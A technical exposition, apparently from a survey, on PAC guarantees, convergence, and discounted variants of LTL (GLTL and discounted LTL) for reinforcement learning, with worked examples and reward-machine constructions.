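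### Why a guarantee for the reward doesn't carry over

Discounted rewards do have PAC guarantees. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) give a general reason in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. They call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that every such objective is PAC-learnable, by reducing it to a task of H steps. They also prove that an objective is PAC-learnable if a program can compute the score of any run to any desired accuracy.

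A discounted total meets this condition because distant rewards contribute little to it. At γ = 0.99, rewards after step 459 contribute less than 1 per cent of the largest possible total. At γ = 0.9999, it takes about 46,000 steps to reach that point.

An LTL formula gives each run a score of 1 or 0. Two such scores that differ by less than 1 are equal, so a formula can be uniformly continuous only if the first H labels determine whether it is true, that is, if it is finitary. For LTL, the condition therefore picks out the same formulas as the theorem, although Yang and colleagues show that for objectives in general the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

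One of their three applications is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, where both discount factors are below 1. For any fixed values of these factors, a learner can have a PAC guarantee for that reward, although with γ = 0.99999 an accuracy of 0.01 requires a horizon of about 460,000 steps. Eventual discounting has no such guarantee, because its score for F goal equals the satisfaction probability.

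To see what happens to the guarantee of a discounted reward, suppose the agent in the mirror-image environments receives 1 on reaching the goal, with γ = 0.99. Always choosing the right action earns γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)) on average, and always choosing the wrong one earns 0. The table compares the difference between these two averages with the number of samples that F goal requires at δ = 0.1.

| p | Samples needed for F goal, at least | Reward lost by always choosing wrongly |
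|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.908 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 0.497 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 0.090 |
| 0.0001 | 16,094 | 0.0098 |
| 0.000001 | 1.6 million | 0.0001 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, every policy counts as nearly optimal for the reward once p is 0.0001 or less. A learner can then meet its guarantee about the reward without collecting any data and still return a policy that satisfies F goal with probability 0. The failure comes from accepting a nearly optimal policy, since the optimal policy for the reward is the right one in this example. A smaller tolerance would exclude the wrong action, but how small it must be depends on p.

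An earlier result of Alur and colleagues shows that schemes that alter the simulator don't solve this problem for safety formulas. Such a scheme is robust if, for every ε, there is a tolerance such that any policy within that tolerance of the best for the new objective is within ε of the best for the formula. No scheme can be robust in this sense if its new objective is robust to small errors in the transition probabilities, as a discounted reward is.

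The proof uses the earlier safety example, where a₁ leads to safety with probability p and a₂ leads to a waiting state that leaks with probability q. It compares an exact environment, where p and q are 0, with a nearby one, where both equal a small number η. The scheme has no access to the probabilities, so it makes the same changes to both environments, and the changed versions also differ by at most η.

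If the new objective is robust and η is small enough, a policy that is optimal in the changed version of the nearby environment is nearly optimal in the changed version of the exact one. If the scheme is also robust, the corresponding real policy must maximise the satisfaction probability in the nearby environment and nearly maximise it in the exact one. The first requires taking a₁, but in the exact environment a₁ always leads to the hazard while waiting is perfectly safe, so no policy meets both requirements.

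This result is stronger in one respect than the absence of a PAC guarantee, because it holds even when the tolerance for the new objective depends on the transition probabilities, which a PAC learner couldn't use. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a scheme could be robust with no limit on the number of real steps per simulated step.

### Guarantees that need extra knowledge

The theorem need not apply if the learner knows something about the environment in advance. The simplest assumption is that it knows a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. After enough attempts, it can then rule out a transition it has never seen. Yang and colleagues credit Brázdil and colleagues with a 2014 algorithm that uses this kind of assumption.

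Knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, isn't enough for a guarantee. In the mirror-image environments, it would reveal the right action at once. But suppose each action can lead to either the goal or the trap, and 99 per cent of exits under one action reach the goal, compared with 1 per cent under the other. The two environments then have the same possible transitions, so the learner again has to wait for an exit. An algorithm by Fu and Topcu from 2014 uses a map of the possible transitions, but Yang and colleagues note that its guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state.

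*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes that the time an agent needs to show its long-run behaviour is known. Under a fixed memoryless policy, a run eventually settles in a set of states that it keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run visits every state of such a set twice. For an environment, T is the largest value over all deterministic memoryless policies. In the mirror-image environments with ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000 steps at p = 0.001 and 3 million at p = 0.000001, so the assumption about T replaces one about p.

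If T is known, an evaluator can use finite trajectories to estimate the satisfaction probability of a fixed policy on the product. The evaluator runs the policy for T steps, finds the set of states in which the run appears to have settled, and checks whether a run that stays there is accepting. With ε = 0.05, about 600 runs estimate the satisfaction probability to within 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence. This would resolve the uncertainty about visit counts and violation rates in the benchmarks described earlier, but T is unknown for those environments.

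Perez and colleagues use optimism to find a good policy. Their algorithm keeps a model of the product and treats an action in a state as unknown until it has tried the action there k times. It assumes that unknown actions lead straight to permanent success, which steers the agent towards whatever it hasn't explored. The algorithm computes the best policy in this model, follows it for T steps from the start, updates the model and repeats. It stops when its current policy can no longer reach anything unknown within T steps.

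With a suitable k, the returned policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound on the number of samples grows with the cube of T.

The guarantee requires many trials even for a tiny problem. One test used a grid in which the agent must keep returning to two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k gives about 71 million trials of each action in each state, or 3.4 billion in all. This guarantees a satisfaction probability within 0.3 of the best, with 90% confidence. The algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every policy Perez and colleagues saw it return was optimal. They also found that a small k was usually enough on a chain of eight states, so the bounds are probably much too conservative.

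A designer who knows only the smallest transition probability can use it to bound T, but the result may be useless. Perez and colleagues prove that T is at most

2n log(ε/2)/log(1 − pₘᵢₙⁿ),

where n is the number of states and pₘᵢₙ is the smallest positive transition probability. In the grid, pₘᵢₙ is 0.2, and the bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19.

For formulas like F goal, Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2024 algorithm by Svoboda and colleagues that relies on the expected conditional distance, roughly the average number of steps to the goal on runs that reach it. This distance can be small even when an irrelevant part of the environment contains very rare transitions, but the learner doesn't know it in advance.

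Another option is to weaken the guarantee. In 2019, Ashok and colleagues proposed an algorithm that runs for a chosen time and then reports the tolerance it has achieved. Yang and colleagues point out that this tolerance may be 1, which guarantees nothing. Even so, reporting it is more useful than giving a guarantee based on a wrong guess about the environment.

### Regret and convergence without a deadline

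Some guarantees cover the whole course of learning instead of a single policy. Regret is the total amount by which the policies used in each episode fall short of the best one. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average shortfall goes to zero. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2025 algorithm by Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani with a guarantee of this kind for LTL, and object that it allows infinitely many bad policies. A learner could use a bad policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, yet have used one only 1,000 times after a million episodes.

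The theorem also limits regret bounds. Suppose episodes had a fixed length and the bound didn't depend on the transition probabilities. A learner could then run long enough to make the average shortfall tiny and return the policy from a randomly chosen episode. That would give a PAC guarantee, which the theorem rules out, so any regret bound for the formulas it covers must depend on something the learner doesn't know.

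Palasamudram and colleagues instead guarantee convergence. With probability 1, their learner returns only optimal policies from some stage onwards. In stage k, the tolerance, the permitted failure probability and the assumed lower bound on the transition probabilities are all 2⁻ᵏ. The learner then takes enough samples for a PAC guarantee that holds if the assumed bound is correct.

The proof follows from how these numbers shrink.

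1. At some stage, 2⁻ᵏ falls below the smallest transition probability. The assumption is true from then on, so each stage has a valid PAC guarantee.
2. The learner considers only deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a fixed gap between the best and the next best, as in the method of Le and colleagues. Once the tolerance falls below this gap, a policy within the tolerance must be optimal.
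3. The permitted failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

Suppose the smallest transition probability is 0.001 and the gap is 0.01. Both conditions hold from stage 10, and with probability at least 0.998, every stage from then on returns an optimal policy. In the mirror-image environments with p = 0.000001, the guarantee starts at stage 20. Before that, the learner may observe no transition out of the starting state and treat leaving it as impossible.

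This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the learner never knows which stage it needs. Palasamudram and colleagues give a lower bound on the gap, but it depends on the numbers of states and actions and on the denominators of the transition probabilities. For four states, two actions and a largest common denominator of 10, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, which the tolerance reaches only at stage 78. A learner that knew these quantities could name a safe stage in advance, but its PAC guarantee would then rely on extra knowledge, like those of the methods above.

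The proof also requires far more samples than the experiments could have used. It requires sampling every relevant action a number of times proportional to r²/(ε²p²ʳ), where r is the number of steps the model has to look ahead, and ε and p are both 2⁻ᵏ at stage k. Even for r = 1, the full formula gives more than 10²² samples at stage 16, which the learner reached on the dining philosophers benchmark. Palasamudram and colleagues acknowledge making practical adjustments to the algorithm. The good policies that appeared early on the nine benchmarks are therefore encouraging evidence about the adjusted program, but the convergence theorem doesn't explain why they appeared early.

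## Logics that discount openly

A learner that becomes optimal at some unknown stage is little use to someone who needs a guarantee by a certain date. Yang and colleagues list ways to get such a guarantee, one of which is to keep LTL's notation but give its operators a "less demanding" meaning. If the formula discounts the future, a discounted reward can match it exactly. The user then has to check whether the formula, with its new meaning, still describes the intended task.

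### Operators that expire

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) proposes geometric LTL (GLTL), in which every temporal operator except X expires with a constant probability θ at each step. F_θ goal holds if the agent reaches the goal before the operator expires, and G_θ ¬hazard holds if the agent avoids the hazard until then. A policy's value is the probability that the formula holds, taken over the randomness of both the environment and the expiry.

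A small machine with random transitions runs alongside the environment, much like the automaton in a product MDP. For F_θ goal, it applies two rules at each step:

- if the agent is at the goal, the machine accepts and gives a reward of 1;
- otherwise it rejects with probability θ and continues with probability 1 − θ.

If the agent first reaches the goal at step T, the operator must last T steps, which has probability (1 − θ)ᵀ. With γ = 1 − θ, the policy's value is the expected value of γᵀ, counting runs that never arrive as 0. This equals the expected discounted total for a reward of 1 on arrival. Discounting at 0.99 ranked the earlier routes as if each step had a 1 per cent chance of ending the run, and GLTL makes that chance part of the task.

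Littman and colleagues wanted specifications that work in many environments without retuning. In their example, an agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state. One action passes through a bad state for a single step and then leads to the goal. The other leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise traps the agent in a bad state forever. Only the second action can satisfy the formula. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty for every step in a bad state, the second action is optimal at p = 0.1 if the penalty exceeds 0.16. At p = 0.3, no penalty makes the second action optimal, because the expected penalty for the trap is larger than the penalty for the single bad step.

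GLTL ranks the actions correctly for every p below 1, because a run fails at its first bad state and later bad states don't matter. The correct ranking comes from the machine's memory rather than from expiry, so a reward machine that penalises only the first bad state could also produce it. Expiry makes the best policy depend on how long each route takes. Littman and colleagues acknowledge that their policies tend to favour satisfying formulas quickly.

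Nested operators are harder to define. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, call their meaning in GLTL unclear. In G_θ F_θ charge, for example, the outer operator may expire while the agent is on its way to the charger. The run then succeeds at once under the transition rules of Littman and colleagues, but under the formal definition Yang and colleagues give, the agent must still reach the charger before the inner operator expires.

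Yang and colleagues also prove that GLTL is PAC-learnable. Their proof relies on a step at which all the operators expire together. With θ = 0.01 and an accuracy of 0.01, this gives a horizon of 459 steps for one operator and about 46,000 for two. The second horizon is very conservative, since the truth of G_θ F_θ charge is settled after about 200 steps on average.

Under either definition, using the same θ for both operators brings back the preference for frequent visits. Suppose the agent charges every k steps forever. In each cycle, the outer operator has k chances to expire, which would count as success, and the inner operator has k − 1, which would count as failure. For very small θ, the value is about k/(2k − 1), or just over one half for k = 100. A gamble that leads with probability 0.6 to charging at every step has a higher value, however small θ is. Preventing this requires the inner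 operator to expire much more rarely than the outer one, much as the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues requires one discount factor to approach 1 faster than the other.

### Values between 0 and 1

Discounted LTL gives each run a value between 0 and 1 without any random expiry. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, introduced this version to measure how well a system satisfies a specification. For example, a server that answers requests promptly should score higher than one that answers them late. Alur and colleagues adapt it to reinforcement learning with the following rules for a run w:

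- a basic fact has value 1 if it holds at the first step and 0 otherwise;
- ¬φ has value 1 minus the value of φ;
- φ ∨ ψ ("or") has the larger of the two values, and φ ∧ ψ the smaller;
- X_γ φ has γ times the value of φ on w[1:];
- φ U_γ ψ has the highest value, over all i, of the smallest of these numbers: γⁱ times the value of ψ on w[i:], and γʲ times the value of φ on w[j:] for each j < i.

The formula F_γ goal has value γᵀ if the agent first reaches the goal at step T. The formula G_γ ¬hazard has value 1 − γᵀ if the agent first enters the hazard at step T, and 1 if it never does. A policy's value is the average over its runs.

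For these two formulas, discounted LTL agrees with GLTL when γ = 1 − θ. The logics differ when formulas are combined. Suppose the agent reaches both a and b at step 69, with γ = 0.99. F_γ a and F_γ b each have a value of about 0.5, so the value of their conjunction in discounted LTL is also about 0.5. In GLTL it is about 0.25, because the two operators expire independently and neither may expire before the agent reaches a and b.

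### Learning and memory

Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL has a PAC guarantee if every temporal operator has a discount factor below 1. As with discounted rewards, a finite horizon determines the value to any chosen accuracy, even with nested operators. If the largest discount factor is 0.99, an accuracy of 0.01 takes 459 steps. The theorem shows that learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that the algorithm in the proof is practical. That algorithm records the whole history of labels, and even with a single basic fact there are 2⁴⁵⁹, or about 10¹³⁸, histories of that length.

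An optimal policy may also need unlimited memory, which ordinary LTL never requires in a finite environment. Suppose a robot waits for a lift that arrives with a fixed probability at each step and takes the robot to a workshop. The robot can work there for any number of steps, then go home and stay there. The formula is F₁G₂ work ∧ F₂ home, with a discount factor of 0.98 for F₁ and 0.99 for G₂ and F₂.

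If the robot waits n steps and works m steps, the value is the smaller of 0.98ⁿ(1 − 0.99ᵐ) and 0.99ⁿ⁺ᵐ. More work raises the first expression and lowers the second, so the best m makes them roughly equal. A longer wait shrinks the first expression faster than the second, so the robot has to work longer to compensate. The best m is about 74 after a wait of 10 steps, 132 after 100 and 506 after 500. Because the wait can be arbitrarily long, the optimal policy needs an unbounded counter.

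A finite counter loses little value, because the best achievable value after a 500-step wait is below 0.0001. With one shared discount factor of 0.99, the best m is always about 69 and the problem disappears. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) makes the related point in its title that combining objectives with different time preferences requires rewards that depend on more than the current state.

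### Turning a formula into a reward machine

If all operators share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues can turn any formula into a finite reward machine whose total discounted reward equals the formula's value on every run. One such formula is F_γ goal ∨ G_γ ¬hazard, which requires the agent to reach the goal or stay out of the hazard forever.

The machine for F_γ goal gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal at step T and 1 − γ at every step from then on, for a discounted sum of γᵀ. To negate a formula, the construction replaces each reward c with (1 − γ) − c. A constant reward of 1 − γ has a discounted sum of 1, so this changes the total from v to 1 − v. The machine for G_γ ¬hazard therefore gives 1 − γ at every step until the agent enters the hazard, and 0 afterwards.

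The combined machine must produce the larger of the two totals, but it has to give rewards before the larger total is known. It runs both machines and gives whatever reward keeps its own total equal to the larger total so far. It also records the lead of F over G, which after n steps is the difference between their totals divided by γⁿ. All later rewards together can change this lead by at most 1, so once it reaches 1 or −1, the machine can stop tracking the trailing formula.

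With γ = 2/3, each separate machine gives either 0 or 1/3. The agent spends step 0 in a safe cell and then enters a cell that is both the goal and a hazard.

| Step | Reward for F | Reward for G | Combined reward | Lead of F afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 11/16 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 49/32 |

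At step 1 the combined reward is 0 because F is still catching up. At step 2 it is only the amount by which F overtakes G. After step 4 the lead exceeds 1, so the machine drops G and continues with F alone. The combined total is 1/3 + (4/9)(1/12) + 8/27 = 2/3, where 8/27 is the discounted sum of all rewards from step 3 onwards. This equals the value of F_γ goal, which is larger than the value of G_γ ¬hazard, 1/3.

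With a shared discount factor, only finitely many leads can occur before the machine drops a formula, so the machine needs only finitely many states. The construction uses the same comparison for F and U, applied to copies of a machine started at different steps. The agent can then use any standard algorithm for discounted rewards on the product of the environment and the reward machine.

Discounting also changes the task in this example. If the agent spends its first two steps safely without reaching the goal, the lead falls to −5/4 and the machine permanently drops F_γ goal. At γ = 0.99, this happens after 69 safe steps. An agent that enters the hazard at step 1,000 could still satisfy the ordinary formula by reaching the goal, but it would earn no reward for it.

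### Does a time preference belong in the formula?

The case for discounting rests partly on what users want. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar, in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, argue that in a system that never stops, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) appeals to the same intuition. Almagor and colleagues add that a fixed deadline separates near from far too sharply. With a deadline of 100 steps, arriving at step 100 scores 1 and arriving one step later scores 0. Discounting with γ = 0.99 instead gives scores of 0.366 and 0.362.

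Discounting also helps when the agent can't satisfy the formula. If every policy eventually enters the hazard, ordinary LTL gives them all 0. At γ = 0.99, G_γ ¬hazard gives 0.10 to a policy that enters it at step 10 and 0.99996 to one that avoids it until step 1,000. Preferring later failure is sensible for most machines that wear out. F_γ goal also gives an agent a reason not to put off the goal indefinitely.

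The other argument is robustness. As in the earlier safety example, a risk of 0.00001 per step lowers the probability of satisfying G ¬hazard from 1 to 0. Under G_γ ¬hazard with γ = 0.99, a policy that always takes this risk still has a value of 0.999, so overlooking the risk changes the value by only about 0.001.

At γ = 0.99, the best policy for F_γ goal still takes the risky route at the fork, and the best policy for G_γ ¬hazard still takes the corridor, where it is certain to enter the hazard eventually. The discounted formula is easier to learn because it barely distinguishes the corridor policy from one that is safe forever. Taking a risk to save time and postponing harm are no longer errors in the reward, since both are now optimal under the specification itself.

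Discounted LTL can also rank runs incorrectly when a task must be repeated forever. With γ = 0.99 for both operators, G_γ F_γ charge has a value of 0.38 on a run that charges every 100 steps forever, and 0.87 on a run that charges at each of the first 200 steps and then never again. Only the first run satisfies GF charge. At γ = 0.9999, the values are 0.99 and 0.02, so the run that satisfies the formula ranks higher.

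Discounting can hide a contradiction in a formula. No run satisfies G upright ∧ F ¬upright, but Alur and colleagues show that a formula of this form can have a discounted value of about 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the best policy holds the rod up for 69 steps and then knocks it down. An engineer who wrote this formula by mistake would get a policy with that score instead of an error.

The defence is convincing when the user values promptness or delayed failure, but much weaker when discounting is used only to make learning tractable. In that case the discounted formula is an approximation, and the learned policy should be judged by the probability that it satisfies the original formula.

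### Choosing the discount factors

A discount factor determines how much probability of success an optimal policy will give up to reach the goal sooner. Someone who would give up only one percentage point to reach it 100 steps sooner needs a γ of about 0.9999. For safety, the user has to decide how much a late violation matters. If a violation after a million steps should count half as much as one now, γ must be about 0.9999993. Determining the value to within 0.01 then takes about 6.6 million steps, compared with 459 for γ = 0.99.

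These figures also depend on the length of a step. If a designer changes the simulator from one step per second to ten steps per second, a γ of 0.99 has to become about 0.999 to discount at the same rate per second.

The user must also choose between one discount factor and several. A shared factor allows the reduction to a finite reward machine, but it discounts every part of the formula at the same rate. Someone may want the agent to reach the goal within minutes and avoid the hazard for years. Separate factors can express this but may require unlimited memory. Alur and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can always compute an optimal policy in that case, even when it knows the transition probabilities.

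Some requirements may not suit discounting. Almagor and colleagues keep ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones, because a logic that discounts every "eventually" can't express the undiscounted "eventually". A user could then write G ¬hazard without a discount and discount only the time taken to reach the goal. But the PAC theorem of Alur and colleagues would not cover this formula, because it requires every temporal operator to be discounted.

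Almagor and colleagues also allow other discounting functions, such as 1/(i + 1) for a delay of i steps. With this function, an agent that re-evaluates its plans can reverse its preferences. Suppose it will choose between a certain route of 10 steps and a one-step gamble that succeeds with probability 0.3. When the choice is 100 steps away, the certain route is worth 0.009 and the gamble 0.003. At the moment of choice, the certain route is worth 0.09 and the gamble 0.15. Exponential discounting never causes such reversals, because moving the choice further away shrinks both values by the same factor. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) presents a learning method for general discount functions that can reproduce human-like reversals, but concludes that exponential discounting remains adequate when long tasks need it for stable learning.
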